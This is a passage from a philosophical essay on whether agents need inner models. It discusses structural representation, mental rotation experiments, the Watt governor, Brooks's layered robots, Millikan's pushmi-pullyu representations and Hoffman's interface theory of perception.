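Gładziejewski and Miłkowski (2017), in *Structural representations*, argue that structural similarity can cause an action to succeed. They use the philosopher James Woodward's theory of causation, which roughly says that X causes Y if changing X, and nothing else that affects Y, would change Y. The railway map seems to meet this condition, because the traveller gets more journeys wrong as the map becomes less like the railway.

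One could object that only the marks on the paper cause anything, since nobody can change the likeness without changing either the map or the railway. Gładziejewski and Miłkowski reply that the marks explain what the traveller does but not whether she succeeds. Her success depends on how well the map matches the railway. If engineers build a track from Ash to Dale, the map with the extra line becomes correct, although the ink hasn't changed.

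They contrast the map with an indicator, a state that responds to one condition and triggers a suitable reaction. A thermostat contains a metal strip that bends as a room warms up and switches the heating on or off. The strip's shape at 33 degrees is closer to its shape at 34 than to its shape at 17, so the similarities among its shapes match those among the temperatures. If someone altered the strip so that its shape at 33 was closer to its shape at 17, and adjusted the switch to match, the thermostat would work as well as before. Each shape has to go with the right temperature, but the shapes don't have to be related to one another as the temperatures are.

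Gładziejewski and Miłkowski also distinguish actions controlled by what an agent encounters from actions controlled by predictions. Someone who knows a city well can react to each landmark as she reaches it, turning left at the church and right at the second crossing. A stranger with satellite navigation acts on what the device predicts, and could also use it to compare routes the night before, when there are no landmarks to react to. A Popperian creature needs something like this because the outcome of an action doesn't exist yet when the creature tests it inwardly.

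The argument does not rule out explaining success by indicators. A smoke alarm saves lives because it sounds when there is smoke, and that too is a match between an inner state and the world. Structural representations explain success differently, through relations among several states, which let an animal work out something it could not learn from any single state.

Gładziejewski and Miłkowski expect likeness to help only up to a point. A more detailed model takes more time and memory, and it may predict less well if it includes accidents of past experience that won't recur, a problem statisticians call overfitting.

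They suggest testing the claim by teaching a rat a maze and then distorting the relations among its place cells. If the claim is right, the rat should get worse at finding food in proportion to the distortion. The closest real experiments have instead changed which place the cells signal. In 2020, Nick Robinson, Michael Häusser and colleagues used light to activate the place cells for a spot where mice had learned to lick for a reward in virtual reality, and the mice licked as if they were there. This shows that place cell activity influences what an animal does, but the researchers did not alter how the cells were related to one another.

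### Who needs structure, and for what?

William Ramsey, a defender of structural representation, asked in his 2007 book *Representation Reconsidered* what a state must do inside an organism to count as a representation. *Ramsey Reconsiders Representation*, a review of the book, lists models and indicators among the four notions he compares. Ramsey thought that an indicator does nothing more than a relay in a circuit, whereas a model functions as a representation because the organism uses it as a stand-in for something else. He concluded that many theories that use the term "representation", including theories of neural networks, do not explain behaviour by representation, because they involve only indicators or something equally simple.

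Robert Cummins was more interested in how a representation can be wrong. In 1996 he described an imaginary car that drives through a maze without sensors. As the car moves, its wheels pull a slotted card through it, and a pin in the slot steers the car. If the slot bends wherever the maze does, the car gets through. Cummins held that the card represents whatever has the same structure as its slot, and that the car's use of the card determines only which maze the card is supposed to fit. If someone puts the card for one maze into a car in another, the card still represents the first maze correctly, and the error is in applying it to the second.

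Nicholas Shea, by contrast, holds that a structure represents anything only if something uses it. This disagreement matters because two old objections make it hard to believe that structure alone is enough for representation.

### Dukes and spoons

In *Languages of Art* (1968), the philosopher Nelson Goodman pointed out that likeness, unlike representation, works in both directions. The Duke of Wellington is as much like his portrait as it is like him, but he doesn't represent it. Everything is also perfectly like itself, but hardly anything represents itself. Similarly, the railway shares the map's structure but doesn't represent the map.

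The exact definition allows some correspondences that run only one way. If a map has two dots for one station, each dot corresponds to one station, but that station corresponds to two dots. But this doesn't answer Goodman's objection, because a map with one dot for each station is still a map, even though its correspondence runs both ways.

Craik had already accepted the symmetry. He wrote that the only logical distinction between a model and its object lies in "cheapness, speed, and convenience". Shipbuilders tested a small model of the liner *Queen Mary* in a tank because that was easier than testing a full-sized ship, and nobody tests liners to design toy boats. His answer is reasonable, but it depends on someone using the model for a purpose, so likeness is at most part of what makes something a model.

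The other objection comes from the mathematician Max Newman. Bertrand Russell had argued in 1927 that we can know only the structure of the things we don't perceive. Newman (1928) replied in *Mr. Russell's "Causal Theory of Perception"* that this would amount to knowing only how many things there are, because any collection has every structure that its size allows.

We can see why with four spoons in a drawer. They make six pairs, and a two-way relation either holds or doesn't hold between the spoons in each pair, so there are 2⁶, or 64, such relations. One of these links the first spoon to the second, the second to the third, and the third to the fourth, with no other links. Under that relation, the spoons have the structure of the railway from Ash to Dale. Under the other 63, they have the structures of all the other ways to connect four stations. Saying that the spoons share a structure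 with the railway therefore tells us only that there are four spoons.

Newman argued on pages 145 and 146 that such relations can't be dismissed as artificial just because somebody has listed the pairs. His example has four objects named a, α, β and γ, and a relation that holds between a and each of the others. This relation can be given as a list of pairs, but it is also the relation of having names from different alphabets, which is trivial but real. Russell would therefore have to say that only important relations count, but he couldn't identify the important ones if he knew only which things relations connect.

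However, people who study inner models know more than Russell assumed we could, because they can investigate a particular relation among brain cells and find out whether it affects what the animal does. Newman allows for this on page 140, where he says that a claim about structure can be important if it concerns "a given, definite, relation".

### Relations that make a difference

Shea requires that some later process in the animal respond to the relation among its inner states, and that the corresponding relation in the world matter to what the animal is doing. The listed relation among the spoons fails this test because nothing in anyone's head responds to it. Goodman's objection that resemblance is symmetric and representation isn't also loses its force, because a rat may use its place cells to get around a maze, and that use goes only one way.

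The requirement also excludes some correspondences that look natural. Vervet monkeys give different alarm calls for eagles, leopards and snakes. We can rank the predators by how far off the ground they usually are, and rank the calls to match. But a monkey that hears the eagle call responds to that call alone, without comparing it with the other two, so the ranking plays no part in its response.

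Shea's main example of a relation that an animal uses comes from place cells in rats. Cells for nearby places tend to activate one another, and a sequence of them can become active before the rat sets off. If the rat chooses the route with the shortest sequence, it is using a relation among cells to compare distances. Shea and Artiga both only suppose that rats choose this way, and there is reason for caution because evidence shows that these forward sequences also occur in open spaces and in sleep.

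Whether the brain contains a map in this sense doesn't depend on how its cells are physically arranged. In the hippocampus, the cells for neighbouring places are generally not next to each other. In the primary visual cortex, neighbouring cells do respond to neighbouring points in the scene, but Artiga notes that this arrangement may only keep the connections short. If so, moving the cells without changing their connections would not affect how well the animal sees.

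Artiga applies a similar test to simple creatures. A cricket has cells that respond to the ultrasound of hunting bats. Suppose such a cell fires 50 times as fast when the cricket hears ultrasound as when it doesn't, and a drug raises this to 100 times. The cricket still escapes as long as the cell switches on at the right moments, so the relation between the cell's two states doesn't matter. But a bee that has learned to link yellow with nectar depends on a relation, because the strength of the link should reflect how reliably yellow goes with nectar in the world. If a child paints all the flowers in a garden pink, bees there may learn to link pink with nectar, and they will go hungry when the paint wears off.

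Whether the bee has a structural representation depends on how strict the definition is. Artiga gives five definitions, each adding a requirement to the one before.

| What the definition adds | Mechanism that meets it |
|---|---|
| A correspondence helps explain why the states work | The cricket's ultrasound cell |
| Relations among the states must themselves match the world | The bee's link between yellow and nectar |
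| Some component responds to those relations | Cells that fire in step to mark two features as belonging to one object |
| The system performs several mathematical operations on the states | A bee that compares its view with a stored snapshot of the place where it found food |
| The system can work without current input from the world | The rat's place cells |

Artiga uses this series to argue against defenders of structural representation. If the definition is loose, nearly every indicator qualifies, and the term no longer picks out anything special. If it is strict, the features added to the correspondence may be what make something a representation. The cricket and the rat both rely on a correspondence, but only the rat can use its cells to consider a place where it isn't. That ability already seems a good reason to say that the rat represents places, so the shared structure may matter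 little. Artiga also doubts that the added features usually occur together. For example, a body clock is a simple kind of detector, yet it keeps time for days without light.

This is a good objection to the claim that structure is what makes a state a representation, but a much weaker one to the claim that structure helps a Popperian creature choose. Artiga agrees that a correspondence can help cause success, and that planning without current input probably requires one. Working off-line lets an animal test an action before taking it, but a rat whose test used the wrong relations among places would go the wrong way.

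### Does the pilots' book have a structure?

Dennett's book for pilots seems to be a counterexample, since sentences don't behave like aircraft. The answer depends on what is in the book and how someone uses it.

In the crudest version, a device looks up a warning light in a book and locks a lever. Relations between pages make no difference, since the device would still lock the right lever if the pages were shuffled. But one relation within each page does matter. The name of the light stands next to the name of the move, which corresponds to the fact that the move is fatal to the aircraft when the light is on. The device treats that relation in the same way on every page, so the book has a little usable structure, much as the bee's link does.

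A book of principles shares more structure with what it represents. Suppose it contains three principles: if the left engine fails, the nose swings left; if the nose swings left, the left wing drops; and if the left wing stays down, the aircraft starts to spiral towards the ground. A reader can connect them because each one after the first begins where the previous one ends, and the order of her steps matches the order of causes. If a printer mixed up the endings, she would reach the wrong conclusion. Heemskerk and Piccinini, in *Predication as Structural Representation*, go further and find structural representation in predication itself, the linking of a subject to a predicate.

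On page 191 of *Brainstorms*, Dennett says that a good computer simulation of a hurricane amounts to an immense collection of statements about what will result if certain conditions hold. He adds that programmers could fill such a collection reliably only by deriving the statements from general laws. By that standard, a flight simulator generates the pages of a complete book as the pilot needs them.

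The book therefore refutes the claim that an inner model must work through events as the world does, but not the weaker claim that some relation inside the model must match the world and affect the choice. This weaker requirement excludes very little, but some of Dennett's simplest filters don't meet it. For example, a cook's aversion to a stove's indicator light can be a single state, with no parts whose relations could match anything.

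A richer structure lets a model hold the same information in fewer entries and makes it easier to correct. A map of the four stations needs three lines, while a table with the number of stages for each journey needs six entries. For a railway with 100 stations in a row, the map needs 99 lines and the table 4,950 entries. If a flood closes the track between the fiftieth and fifty-first stations, the owner of the map erases one line, but the owner of the table has to correct 2,500 entries, one for each journey that crosses the gap. But someone with the table can look up an answer at once, while someone with the map has to count the stages. An animal that makes few journeys, in surroundings that don't change, might do better with the table.

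### Turning objects over in the mind

Mental imagery has been the main test case for the idea that human thought relies on a richer, picture-like structure. Dennett discusses it in "Two Approaches to Mental Images", another essay in *Brainstorms*. In his example, a woman called Lucy wants to know whether she could touch her right elbow to her left knee while touching her left elbow to her right knee. She imagines trying it instead of contorting herself. This is an inner test of an action, and it certainly seems to involve a picture.

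Dennett argues that Lucy knows she believes she had an image but not what caused the belief, so she can't settle whether the cause was like a picture. He compares her to a tribe that believes in a forest god called Feenoman. Anthropologists could write down everything the tribe believes about Feenoman and treat the tribe as the authority on what it believes. But if they looked for the cause of those beliefs, they might find a god or they might find Sam the Shaman playing tricks. Similarly, whatever normally causes beliefs about mental images might be like a picture or nothing like one. Dennett leaves this to experiments, though he says in a footnote that he cautiously favours the sceptics.

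In the best-known experiment, published in 1971, Roger Shepard and Jacqueline Metzler showed eight people pairs of drawings of objects made of cubes and asked whether both drawings showed the same object. When the objects matched, people took about one second to answer if they faced the same way and more than four seconds if one was turned 180 degrees. The time increased steadily with the angle, as if people were turning an object in their minds at about 60 degrees a second. Turning it in depth took no longer than turning it flat on the page, so they seemed to be turning a solid object rather than a drawing.

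In 1978, Stephen Kosslyn and colleagues reported a similar result for distance. People memorised a map of an imaginary island with seven landmarks. They concentrated on one landmark in their image of the map, heard the name of another, and imagined a speck moving to it. The farther apart the two were on the map, the longer people took. Unlike a list of landmarks, an inner map would explain this if people had to cross the space between the landmarks.

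Zenon Pylyshyn thought these times reflected what people know about the world. If someone asks you to imagine a speck crossing an island, you know that a longer journey takes longer, and that knowledge alone may make you take longer to imagine it. In a 1981 study, he asked people to imagine a light going out at one place on a map and another coming on elsewhere. The time they needed no longer depended on the distance. If the inner map itself had forced people to cross the space in between, longer distances should have taken longer here too.

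There is some evidence that people don't just act out what they know. In 1982, Ronald Finke and Steven Pinker briefly showed people a pattern of dots, then an arrow on an empty screen, and asked whether the arrow pointed to where a dot had been. Finke and Pinker didn't mention scanning an image, yet people took longer to answer when the dot had been farther from the arrow.

Lynn Cooper had tested mental rotation more directly in 1976. She estimated how fast each person mentally rotated a shape, told them to start, and then showed them the shape partway through. They responded quickly if it appeared at the angle their mental image should have reached, and more slowly the farther it was from that angle. This suggests that the image passes through the angles in between, as a rotating object does.

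Even so, response times can't identify the format. The psychologist John Anderson argued in 1978 that a theory of inner pictures and a theory of inner descriptions can predict the same times if each makes suitable assumptions about mental processing. A computer that stored an object as a list of coordinates, and recalculated them one degree at a time, would also take longer for larger angles. This matters less for the question of structure than it did for the debate about pictures, because the list would still pass through states that correspond in order to the positions of a turning object. It could therefore be a structural representation in Shea's sense without being an image.

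Such a process may be only one way to do the task. In 2010, Adam Zeman and colleagues described a man, known as MX, who had suddenly lost the ability to form mental images. He could still judge accurately whether two drawings showed the same object, but his response times did not increase with the angle between them in the usual way. We can't tell from one patient what his brain did instead, but he seems to have been able to work out how an object would look from another side without mentally rotating anything.

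## Can an agent act well with no model, or with one that only guides action?

An agent can act well without an inner model as long as its surroundings supply the information it needs when it needs it. But it can't sense the outcome of an action it hasn't performed, so to test actions internally it has to carry some information of its own. This information doesn't have to form a map. Many animals seem to rely on inner states that both register a fact and trigger a response to it. These states work quickly and take little processing, but an animal with only these states adapts badly when its needs change.

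### The Watt governor

The philosopher Tim van Gelder went furthest in doing without inner models. In a 1995 paper, he suggested that a mind may be less like a computer than like the governor that James Watt fitted to steam engines in the 1780s. A mill needed its engine to run at a steady speed even as the load and steam pressure changed. A programmer would have a computer repeatedly measure the speed, compare it with the target, calculate how far to turn the steam valve, and turn it.

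Watt's governor keeps a steam engine's speed steady without measuring or calculating anything. The engine turns an upright spindle, from which two heavy balls hang on hinged arms. When the engine speeds up, the balls swing outwards and raise the arms, which partly close the steam valve through levers. When the engine slows down, the arms drop and the valve opens.

It is tempting to say that the angle of the arms represents the engine's speed, because at any steady speed the two go together:

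cos(angle) = g / (L × w²)

Here g is the acceleration due to gravity, L is the length of the arms, and w is the speed of the spindle in radians per second. With arms 30 centimetres long, the angle is about 34 degrees at 60 turns a minute and 47 degrees at 66.

Van Gelder denies that the angle of the governor's arms represents the engine's speed. The angle matches the speed only while the speed is steady, because the arms lag behind when it changes. The arms and the speed also affect each other at every moment, and he thinks this mutual influence is too intricate to describe as one representing the other. William Bechtel replied in 1998 that the angle does represent the speed. He argued that the valve opens by the right amount only because the angle corresponds to the speed, and that if an arm sticks, the engine runs too fast, much as a person with a false belief makes a mistake.

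Bechtel's reading seems reasonable, but on either reading the governor can't test anything in advance. It responds to the speed the engine has already reached, so the mill's owner couldn't use it to find out what would happen if he connected ten more looms. Because it acts only once an error has begun, it can also overshoot. Some governors made their engines speed up and slow down repeatedly, a fault that James Clerk Maxwell analysed in 1868.

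### Affordances

The psychologist James Gibson similarly denied that an animal's brain needs to construct an inner picture of the scene to perceive it. He held that the light reaching a moving animal contains enough information to guide it. On his account, animals perceive affordances, which are possibilities for action that depend on both the surroundings and the animal. A chair affords sitting to an adult but not to a mouse. Spurrett, in *Affording Affordances*, notes that Gibson counted bad possibilities, such as falling off an edge, as affordances too, and thought that animals directly perceive whether a possibility is good or bad.

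In 1984, William Warren tested the idea with stairs. He showed tall and short men pictures of steps of different heights and asked which ones they could climb without using their hands. Tall men accepted higher steps, but in both groups the limit was about 0.88 times leg length. The men seemed to see the steps in proportion to their own bodies.

Present light can even contain information about the future. In 1976, David Lee pointed out that if an object approaches an observer at a steady speed, then to a close approximation:

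time to contact = size of its image ÷ rate at which the image grows

If a ball's image spans 2 degrees and grows by half a degree per second, the ball will arrive in about four seconds. The catcher can estimate this by dividing the image's size by its growth rate, without knowing the ball's size, distance or speed. Later experiments found that people don't rely on this ratio alone, and that they tend to expect a large, distant object to arrive before a small, near one even when the small one will arrive first. Still, the ratio shows that an animal could anticipate some events without an inner model of them.

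A man who refuses a step that is too high and an infant who won't crawl over the visual cliff have both rejected an action before trying it. Dennett would count both as Popperian. In his 2017 book *From Bacteria to Bach and Back*, he describes brains as control centres for dealing with affordances. Spurrett points out that Dennett takes this notion from James Gibson without sharing Gibson's hostility to inner representation.

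The light reaching an agent's eyes contains information about a ball already on its way or a step in front of it, but much less about what will happen after an action has changed the scene. A climber may see that she can reach a ledge but not whether she could get back down, if the way down is visible only from the ledge.

### Robots without a central model

The roboticist Rodney Brooks made a narrower objection than van Gelder or Gibson. He objected to a central model of the world that a robot must update before it can act. Early mobile robots worked this way and were slow. Hans Moravec's Stanford Cart, which modelled nearby obstacles from camera images, moved about a metre every ten to fifteen minutes.

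In 1991, Brooks summed up his alternative in the slogan "the world is its own best model". A robot that keeps checking its sensors doesn't need to store facts about where things are, which could go out of date. He built such robots in layers, each of which connected sensors to motors and could work without the layers above it. In his first robot, Allen, the lowest layer used sonar to move away from anything close by. The next layer picked a new direction at random every ten seconds or so. A third looked for distant places and steered towards them, overriding the random choices while the lowest layer kept preventing collisions.

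The layers didn't have to share a description of the scene. Another robot from Brooks's laboratory, Herbert, collected empty drink cans from offices. One set of circuits drove the robot up to a can and stopped it. Another set started the arm moving whenever the wheels had stopped turning, without receiving any signal that a can was there.

A project to build a self-driving vehicle for the American military gave Brooks some support from outside his laboratory. In the early 1980s, engineers tried to make the vehicle build a three-dimensional model of the road ahead and plan a path along it. They couldn't recover accurate models from the camera images, and the results were sometimes badly wrong. Two teams then dropped the model and wrote programs that found which part of the image was road and steered to stay on it. Both teams' vehicles drove successfully.

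Brooks meant to exclude a complete, central description of the world with a symbol for each object. Many readers took him to reject every kind of inner representation. *Intelligence without Representation*, a history of the debate that shares its title with his best-known paper, quotes his reply that this criticism is invalid because his robots may contain "representations which are partial models of the world". Jonathan Richens and colleagues have since argued against him with a 2025 theorem that links success at a wide range of goals to having a predictive model.

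But his design fixed the connections between a robot's circuits, so the robot couldn't create new items in memory as it explored possible moves, and any search it made had to be small. Such a robot can avoid a wall very well, but it would have trouble comparing many sequences of actions before performing any of them. R1, the robot in Dennett's story, pulled a bomb out of the room along with its battery. It needed to predict what would happen to the bomb once the wagon moved, because no sensor could have detected that beforehand.

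### Things that aren't there

Andy Clark and Josefa Toribio made this general point in 1994. They accepted, at least for the sake of argument, that the governor and the robots worked without representations, but objected that these were the wrong cases to generalise from because in each one a signal from the surroundings could drive the behaviour. They called a problem "representation-hungry" if no such signal is available, either because the thing is absent, as tomorrow's coffee is, or because its instances have nothing obvious in common. The pope's belongings present the second difficulty, since a ring and a robe look different and neither looks like papal property. An agent that copes with such things seems to need something inside it to stand in for them.

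An inner test is extremely representation-hungry. If the test works, the outcome of a rejected action never happens, so unlike tomorrow's coffee, which will exist, it can never send the agent a signal.

Clark and Toribio said only that nobody had yet explained such cases without representations, not that they had proved representations necessary. In *Defusing the representation-hungry challenge*, Facchin argues that they wrongly assume that when a thing is absent, the surroundings generally contain no usable information about it. He describes Benedetta, who has never been to Milan and lands at an airport 60 kilometres from its cathedral. She can't see the cathedral or remember the way, but she gets there by following signs, reading the metro map and perhaps asking people.

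Some animals and robots use their surroundings or their position in place of memory. Some wasps leave a chemical mark on places they have visited, so they don't have to remember them. Robots with no memory have solved mazes in which an early signal shows which way to turn later. They respond to the signal by moving closer to one wall or the other, and their position preserves the information until they reach the junction.

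Facchin also weakens one of Clark and Toribio's examples. Macaques avoid fighting animals that have groomed a high-ranking female, long after the grooming has stopped, which suggests that they remember who supports whom. But allies tend to stay near each other, and macaques signal their rank so plainly that even untrained people can often read it. A macaque might therefore be able to see much of this information instead of having to remember it.

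Other examples support him less well. He cites jumping spiders, which look over possible routes to their prey before setting off. In 2016, Fiona Cross and Robert Jackson put spiders on a tower from which they could see two boxes, one with prey in it. To reach the prey, a spider had to climb down and choose between two walkways, and by then it could no longer see the prey. All 15 species they tested chose the correct walkway more often than the wrong one. The spiders had gathered the information by looking around, but they had to store it while they walked.

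Facchin also mentions a neural network that learned in the 1980s to tell sonar echoes off rocks from echoes off metal cylinders, which stood in for mines. It could do this without a middle layer, where philosophers usually look for a network's representations. But whatever it had learned about echoes was in the strengths of its connections. A middle layer of twelve units also raised its accuracy on new echoes from 77 to about 85 per cent in one series of tests.

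The rats of Adams and Dickinson are a better test of the argument than the macaques. Some rats had come to dislike the food they earned by pressing a lever, and others had not. Both groups then faced the same lever and no food, so the difference in how much they pressed must have come from something inside them. Facchin could accept this, because he argues only that surroundings are usually informative, not that animals have no representations. He admits that dreaming is very hard to explain without representations, but regards such cases, which are detached from the surroundings, as exceptional. Inner tests of possible actions may also be rare, but they matter more than their number suggests because a single one can keep an animal from a fatal action.

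It is debatable whether the difference between the rats should be called a representation. *Representation-hunger reconsidered* (Degenaar and Myin, 2014) argues that examples involving absent things can't settle this, because the answer depends on whether simpler kinds of cognition already involve representations. That may be right about the term, but the rats still carry information about what follows from pressing and use it to choose, so they have an inner model in the sense that matters for an inner test.

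### Describing and directing at once

If an animal does need an inner state, the next simplest possibility is one that is useful for action and little else. Clark developed this idea in his 1997 book *Being There*, crediting Gibson as an inspiration, and called such states action-oriented representations. An agent would have to interpret a passive model of a room before acting on it, whereas an action-oriented representation describes the surroundings in a form that can control movement directly. For example, an inner state might represent a cup by the reach that would bring a hand to it, without recording the cup's position in the room.

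Ruth Millikan calls signs of this kind pushmi-pullyu representations, after the two-headed animal in Hugh Lofting's Doctor Dolittle stories. *Some Different Ways to Think* (Millikan, 2008) gives the example of the signal in a frog's optic nerve when a fly passes. The signal indicates when and at what angle there is a fly, and it directs the tongue to snap at that time and angle. Similarly, a honeybee's dance shows other bees where nectar is and directs them to go there. Neither sign has separate parts for the fact and the instruction.

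Millikan's term names the mixed content that Dennett's account left open. On her view, a state that normally stops an animal at a cliff edge can both represent the drop and trigger a retreat, without the animal having two thoughts. The state can go wrong because there is no drop or because the animal fails to stop.

Such states have a drawback. The cook's aversion to a stove's indicator light was a pushmi-pullyu representation. Once she had a glove, it became a handicap because she couldn't keep the information about heat while dropping the instruction to stay away.

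Millikan's rat pups show a first step towards more flexible behaviour. In its first few days, a pup that feels a nipple against its face turns and sucks whether or not it is hungry. A few days later, it does so only when hungry. The touch still produces a signal in a full pup, but the signal no longer leads to sucking. Millikan suggests that this is what Gibson meant by perceiving an affordance. The pup registers an opportunity to suck, and its hunger determines whether it does.

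### Choosing between affordances

Hunger can switch one response on or off, but most animals have several opportunities at once. A thirsty animal at a pool may see food on one side and a predator on the other. Spurrett argues that a theory of affordances identifies the actions open to an animal without explaining which one it will take next. Even an animal with only one option has to decide when to act and for how long, because acting uses time and energy.

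Some animals manage with a fixed rule. A giant sea slug eats almost any animal matter it meets, including other sea slugs' eggs. While it is laying its own eggs, it releases a hormone that stops its mouth from moving, so it doesn't eat them. The slug doesn't need to register that eating them would be bad. But the rule is crude, because it also stops the slug from eating any good food nearby.

Rats can do better. Peter Shizgal and Kent Conover let rats choose between levers that delivered sugar solution, pleasurable electrical stimulation of the brain, or both. The combinations show whether a rat can add up different kinds of reward. If a rat prefers a long burst of stimulation to a short one, but switches when the short one comes with sugar, it must have weighed the sugar against the extra stimulation. The rats made fine trade-offs of this kind, and Shizgal and Conover concluded that the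 brain must put all rewards on one scale.

Spurrett makes the weaker claim that a common scale is a good way to choose, without insisting that it is the only way. He calls the inner states that record values on this scale "preferences", and an animal can have them without understanding anything. When monkeys chose where to look to get juice or water, activity in brain areas that help control eye movements varied with how much reward each movement was likely to bring. Paul Cisek has proposed that the brain prepares several possible actions at once, and that these compete while it is still working out the details.

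Gibson had part of an answer, since he believed that animals perceive the value of an affordance. But perceiving that water is good and a predator is bad isn't enough to determine how close the predator has to be before the animal stops drinking. To choose between affordances, the animal must also be able to compare their values.

An inner test needs both prediction and evaluation, and preferences provide only the evaluation. Spurrett says that Skinnerian creatures must have preferences, because they couldn't learn from results without registering some as better than others. A rat with only a stored value for each lever could choose sensibly between them, but it would fail a devaluation test.

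### From instructions to facts

Millikan wrote her paper partly as a response to Dennett's Tower of Generate-and-Test. Dennett arranged creatures by how they come to act well, while she arranges them by the kinds of inner representation they use, so the large steps between creatures fall in different places. She thinks Skinnerian learning makes rather little difference, because an animal that learns by reward may only be acquiring more links of the kind it already had. An animal could follow long, branching chains of affordances, each leading to a place where it is likely to find the next, and behave very flexibly without anything she would call thought.

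Millikan thinks the larger step is to separate facts from instructions. She illustrates the lack of this separation with a story about snakes, which she says is largely apocryphal. In the story, a snake chases a mouse by sight, strikes it by sensing its warmth and swallows it by smell. It registers something to chase, something to strike and something to swallow, but never recognises them as one mouse.

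She suggests two ways in which facts might have become separate from instructions. First, an animal that eats mice and flees from snakes can save effort by using the same eyes to detect both, and a signal that serves several purposes no longer carries one fixed instruction. Second, eyes good enough for these jobs also take in far more than the jobs require, and an animal that can experiment with the surplus may find uses for it that it did not inherit.

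An animal that deals with 20 kinds of object and has 10 needs could require up to 200 direct links to respond suitably to every object under every need. If it stores facts about the objects separately from its needs, it may get by with 20 descriptions and 10 goals. But it then has to combine a fact with a goal to work out what to do, which takes time and can go wrong, so a frog with a fly in front of it is better off with a direct link.

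### Steering by a map

A map is a store of facts that serves many goals, but nobody can steer by a map alone. Millikan makes this point about bees, which she thinks have maps of the area around their hive. A bee also has to perceive where it is and match that place with a place on its map. She calls this a simple inference, because two representations yield a conclusion by having something in common. (Her example is disputed. Some experiments found that bees carried to a new spot could fly straight home, but in a 1991 study by Fred Dyer, they failed when they couldn't see familiar landmarks.)

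Ismael (2006), in *Saving the Baby*, uses the same combination to argue against Dennett. Dennett sometimes compares a person to a termite colony, which builds elaborate mounds although no termite has a plan. On this view, many separate processes in the brain produce our behaviour, and the story each of us tells about a self in charge is a useful fiction. Ismael agrees that the brain contains no little commander, but she thinks Dennett overlooks what an agent gains by representing itself and its surroundings together.

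In her example, a ship's crew take sightings and instrument readings, and they or their computers use these to work out the ship's position and mark it on a chart. An officer or a computer compares that position with the destination, considers different routes and sets a course. The crew carry out the order, and the cycle begins again. Nobody on deck has to know where the ship is, and nobody has to look at the chart, since a computer could use the same information without displaying it.

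This arrangement lets the ship respond differently to the same signal. Suppose two harbours have identical lighthouses, with rocks to the left of one and to the right of the other. A ship that always turned right would be wrecked at the second harbour, but a ship with its position on a chart can steer away from the rocks at both. If its destination changes, it can use the same chart to plan a new route. The ship is also a Popperian machine, because it can reject a course across the rocks without sailing it.

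Ismael contrasts the ship both with termite colonies and with "a Brooksian robot", in which separate circuits each do their own job. Her contrast does not separate having a map from having one place where information is combined. Around 1990, Maja Matarić, working with Brooks, built a layered robot called Toto that kept a map without a central controller. As Toto moved along walls and corridors, it assigned each new landmark its own small circuit and linked it to neighbouring circuits. When someone chose a destination, a signal spread from that landmark's circuit through the others, and Toto used the signal to decide which way to go from wherever it was.

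Toto could therefore head for places beyond the range of its sensors, which is most of what Ismael values in a map. It also had to identify which landmark it was at, which supports her claim about self-location. But Toto's design suggests that the benefit comes from linking the agent's position to stored information rather than from bringing everything together in a single place. Dennett could accept a map like Toto's and still deny that the brain has a headquarters.

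Ismael acknowledges that Dennett's position varies. In other passages he treats the machinery behind our stories about ourselves as a control centre, which is close to her own view. His account of Popperian creatures also requires stored information to influence what they do. Her criticism therefore applies to his comparison with termites but does not affect the hot-stove argument.

Millikan argues that even a good map doesn't make a creature Popperian. Space has a fixed geometry, so a bee that knows where it is and where the hive is can fly straight there. Possible outcomes have no such geometry to give an animal a direct route to its goal. Each action leads to several situations, each of which allows several more actions. If an animal has four options at each step, there are 1,024 possible five-step plans. The animal has to try out sequences inwardly until one leads to its goal, and to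 do that it needs to know which situations can lead to which others.

Millikan thinks a creature that can do this is far removed from bees. Dennett applies the word "Popperian" much more broadly, to include many invertebrates. Millikan does allow for a simple version in which an animal thinks one step ahead and is attracted or repelled by what it expects. The rats seem to do something close to this when they stop working for a food that has made them ill.

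An animal may need more to reject a belief than to reject an action. Millikan argues that an animal can't discover that one of its generalisations is false unless it can represent two things as incompatible. Bee dances, for example, can't show where nectar isn't, and two dances that point to different places don't contradict each other, because there may be nectar in both. A failed action wastes time and energy, which discourages the animal from repeating it, but a false belief has no such effect if the animal never acts on it. Nausea can therefore stop an animal from eating something even if the animal couldn't refute a theory as Popper's scientist does.

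### Rorty's mirror

Richard Rorty's *Philosophy and the Mirror of Nature* (1979) is about what justifies our beliefs, though it may sound like another attack on inner models. Rorty thought that philosophers since Descartes and Locke had pictured the mind as a mirror full of representations, some more accurate than others, which made it philosophy's special task to find out which ones we are entitled to trust. He believed that nobody could do this, because we can't step outside all our beliefs and compare them with the world itself.

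Rorty accused Locke of confusing the cause of a belief with its justification. Light from an apple may cause someone to believe that the apple is red. If asked why she believes it, she has to give a reason, such as that she saw it in daylight, and reasons count only among people who accept them. Rorty concluded that justification is a social practice. He didn't object to psychologists explaining behaviour by inner representations, as long as nobody expected those representations to provide a foundation for knowledge.

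Rorty's argument is about justification, and a rat doesn't have to justify its map to anyone. If the map matches the maze, the rat reaches the food whether or not Rorty is right. His argument therefore doesn't support Brooks or van Gelder, and finding an accurate map in a rat's brain wouldn't refute it.

Rorty later went further and described beliefs as tools for coping with the world, not as pictures of it. He might have said that calling the rat's map accurate is only a way of praising it for working. But as the misprinted railway map showed, a map's accuracy can explain its success before anyone has seen it in use. Researchers could likewise predict a rat's mistakes by comparing its map with their own measurements of the maze. They would have to justify those measurements to one another, which is all Rorty thought anyone could do.

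## Does natural selection favour accurate inner models or merely useful ones?

An accurate map of a maze helps a rat leave more offspring only if it helps the rat find food. Natural selection therefore favours accuracy only where it leads to better choices. It often does, because most animals have several needs and can change their situation by acting, and a signal that only grades things as good or bad gives them too little information. The psychologist Donald Hoffman argues, far more radically, that natural selection drives accurate perception to extinction, so the world is probably nothing like what we see. He and his colleagues support this with a theorem, but the animal that wins in the theorem has accurate information about its world.

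### Icons on a desktop

Hoffman, Singh and Prakash, in *The interface theory of perception*, liken perception to a computer desktop. A file's icon may be blue, rectangular and in the corner of the screen, but the file itself isn't blue, rectangular or in the corner of the computer. The icon is useful because it hides the circuits while letting the user open or delete the file.

According to Hoffman, the objects we see are icons too, and so are space and time. In *Objects of consciousness*, he and Prakash accept that something in the world makes us see a lion, but they call the lion "a species-specific adaptive symbol" and think that whatever causes us to see it almost surely doesn't resemble a lion. One objection is that people who doubt that a charging lion is real will die. Hoffman replies that we should take icons seriously but not literally. Dragging the wrong icon to the bin can destroy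 a year's work, even though the icon looks nothing like the file.

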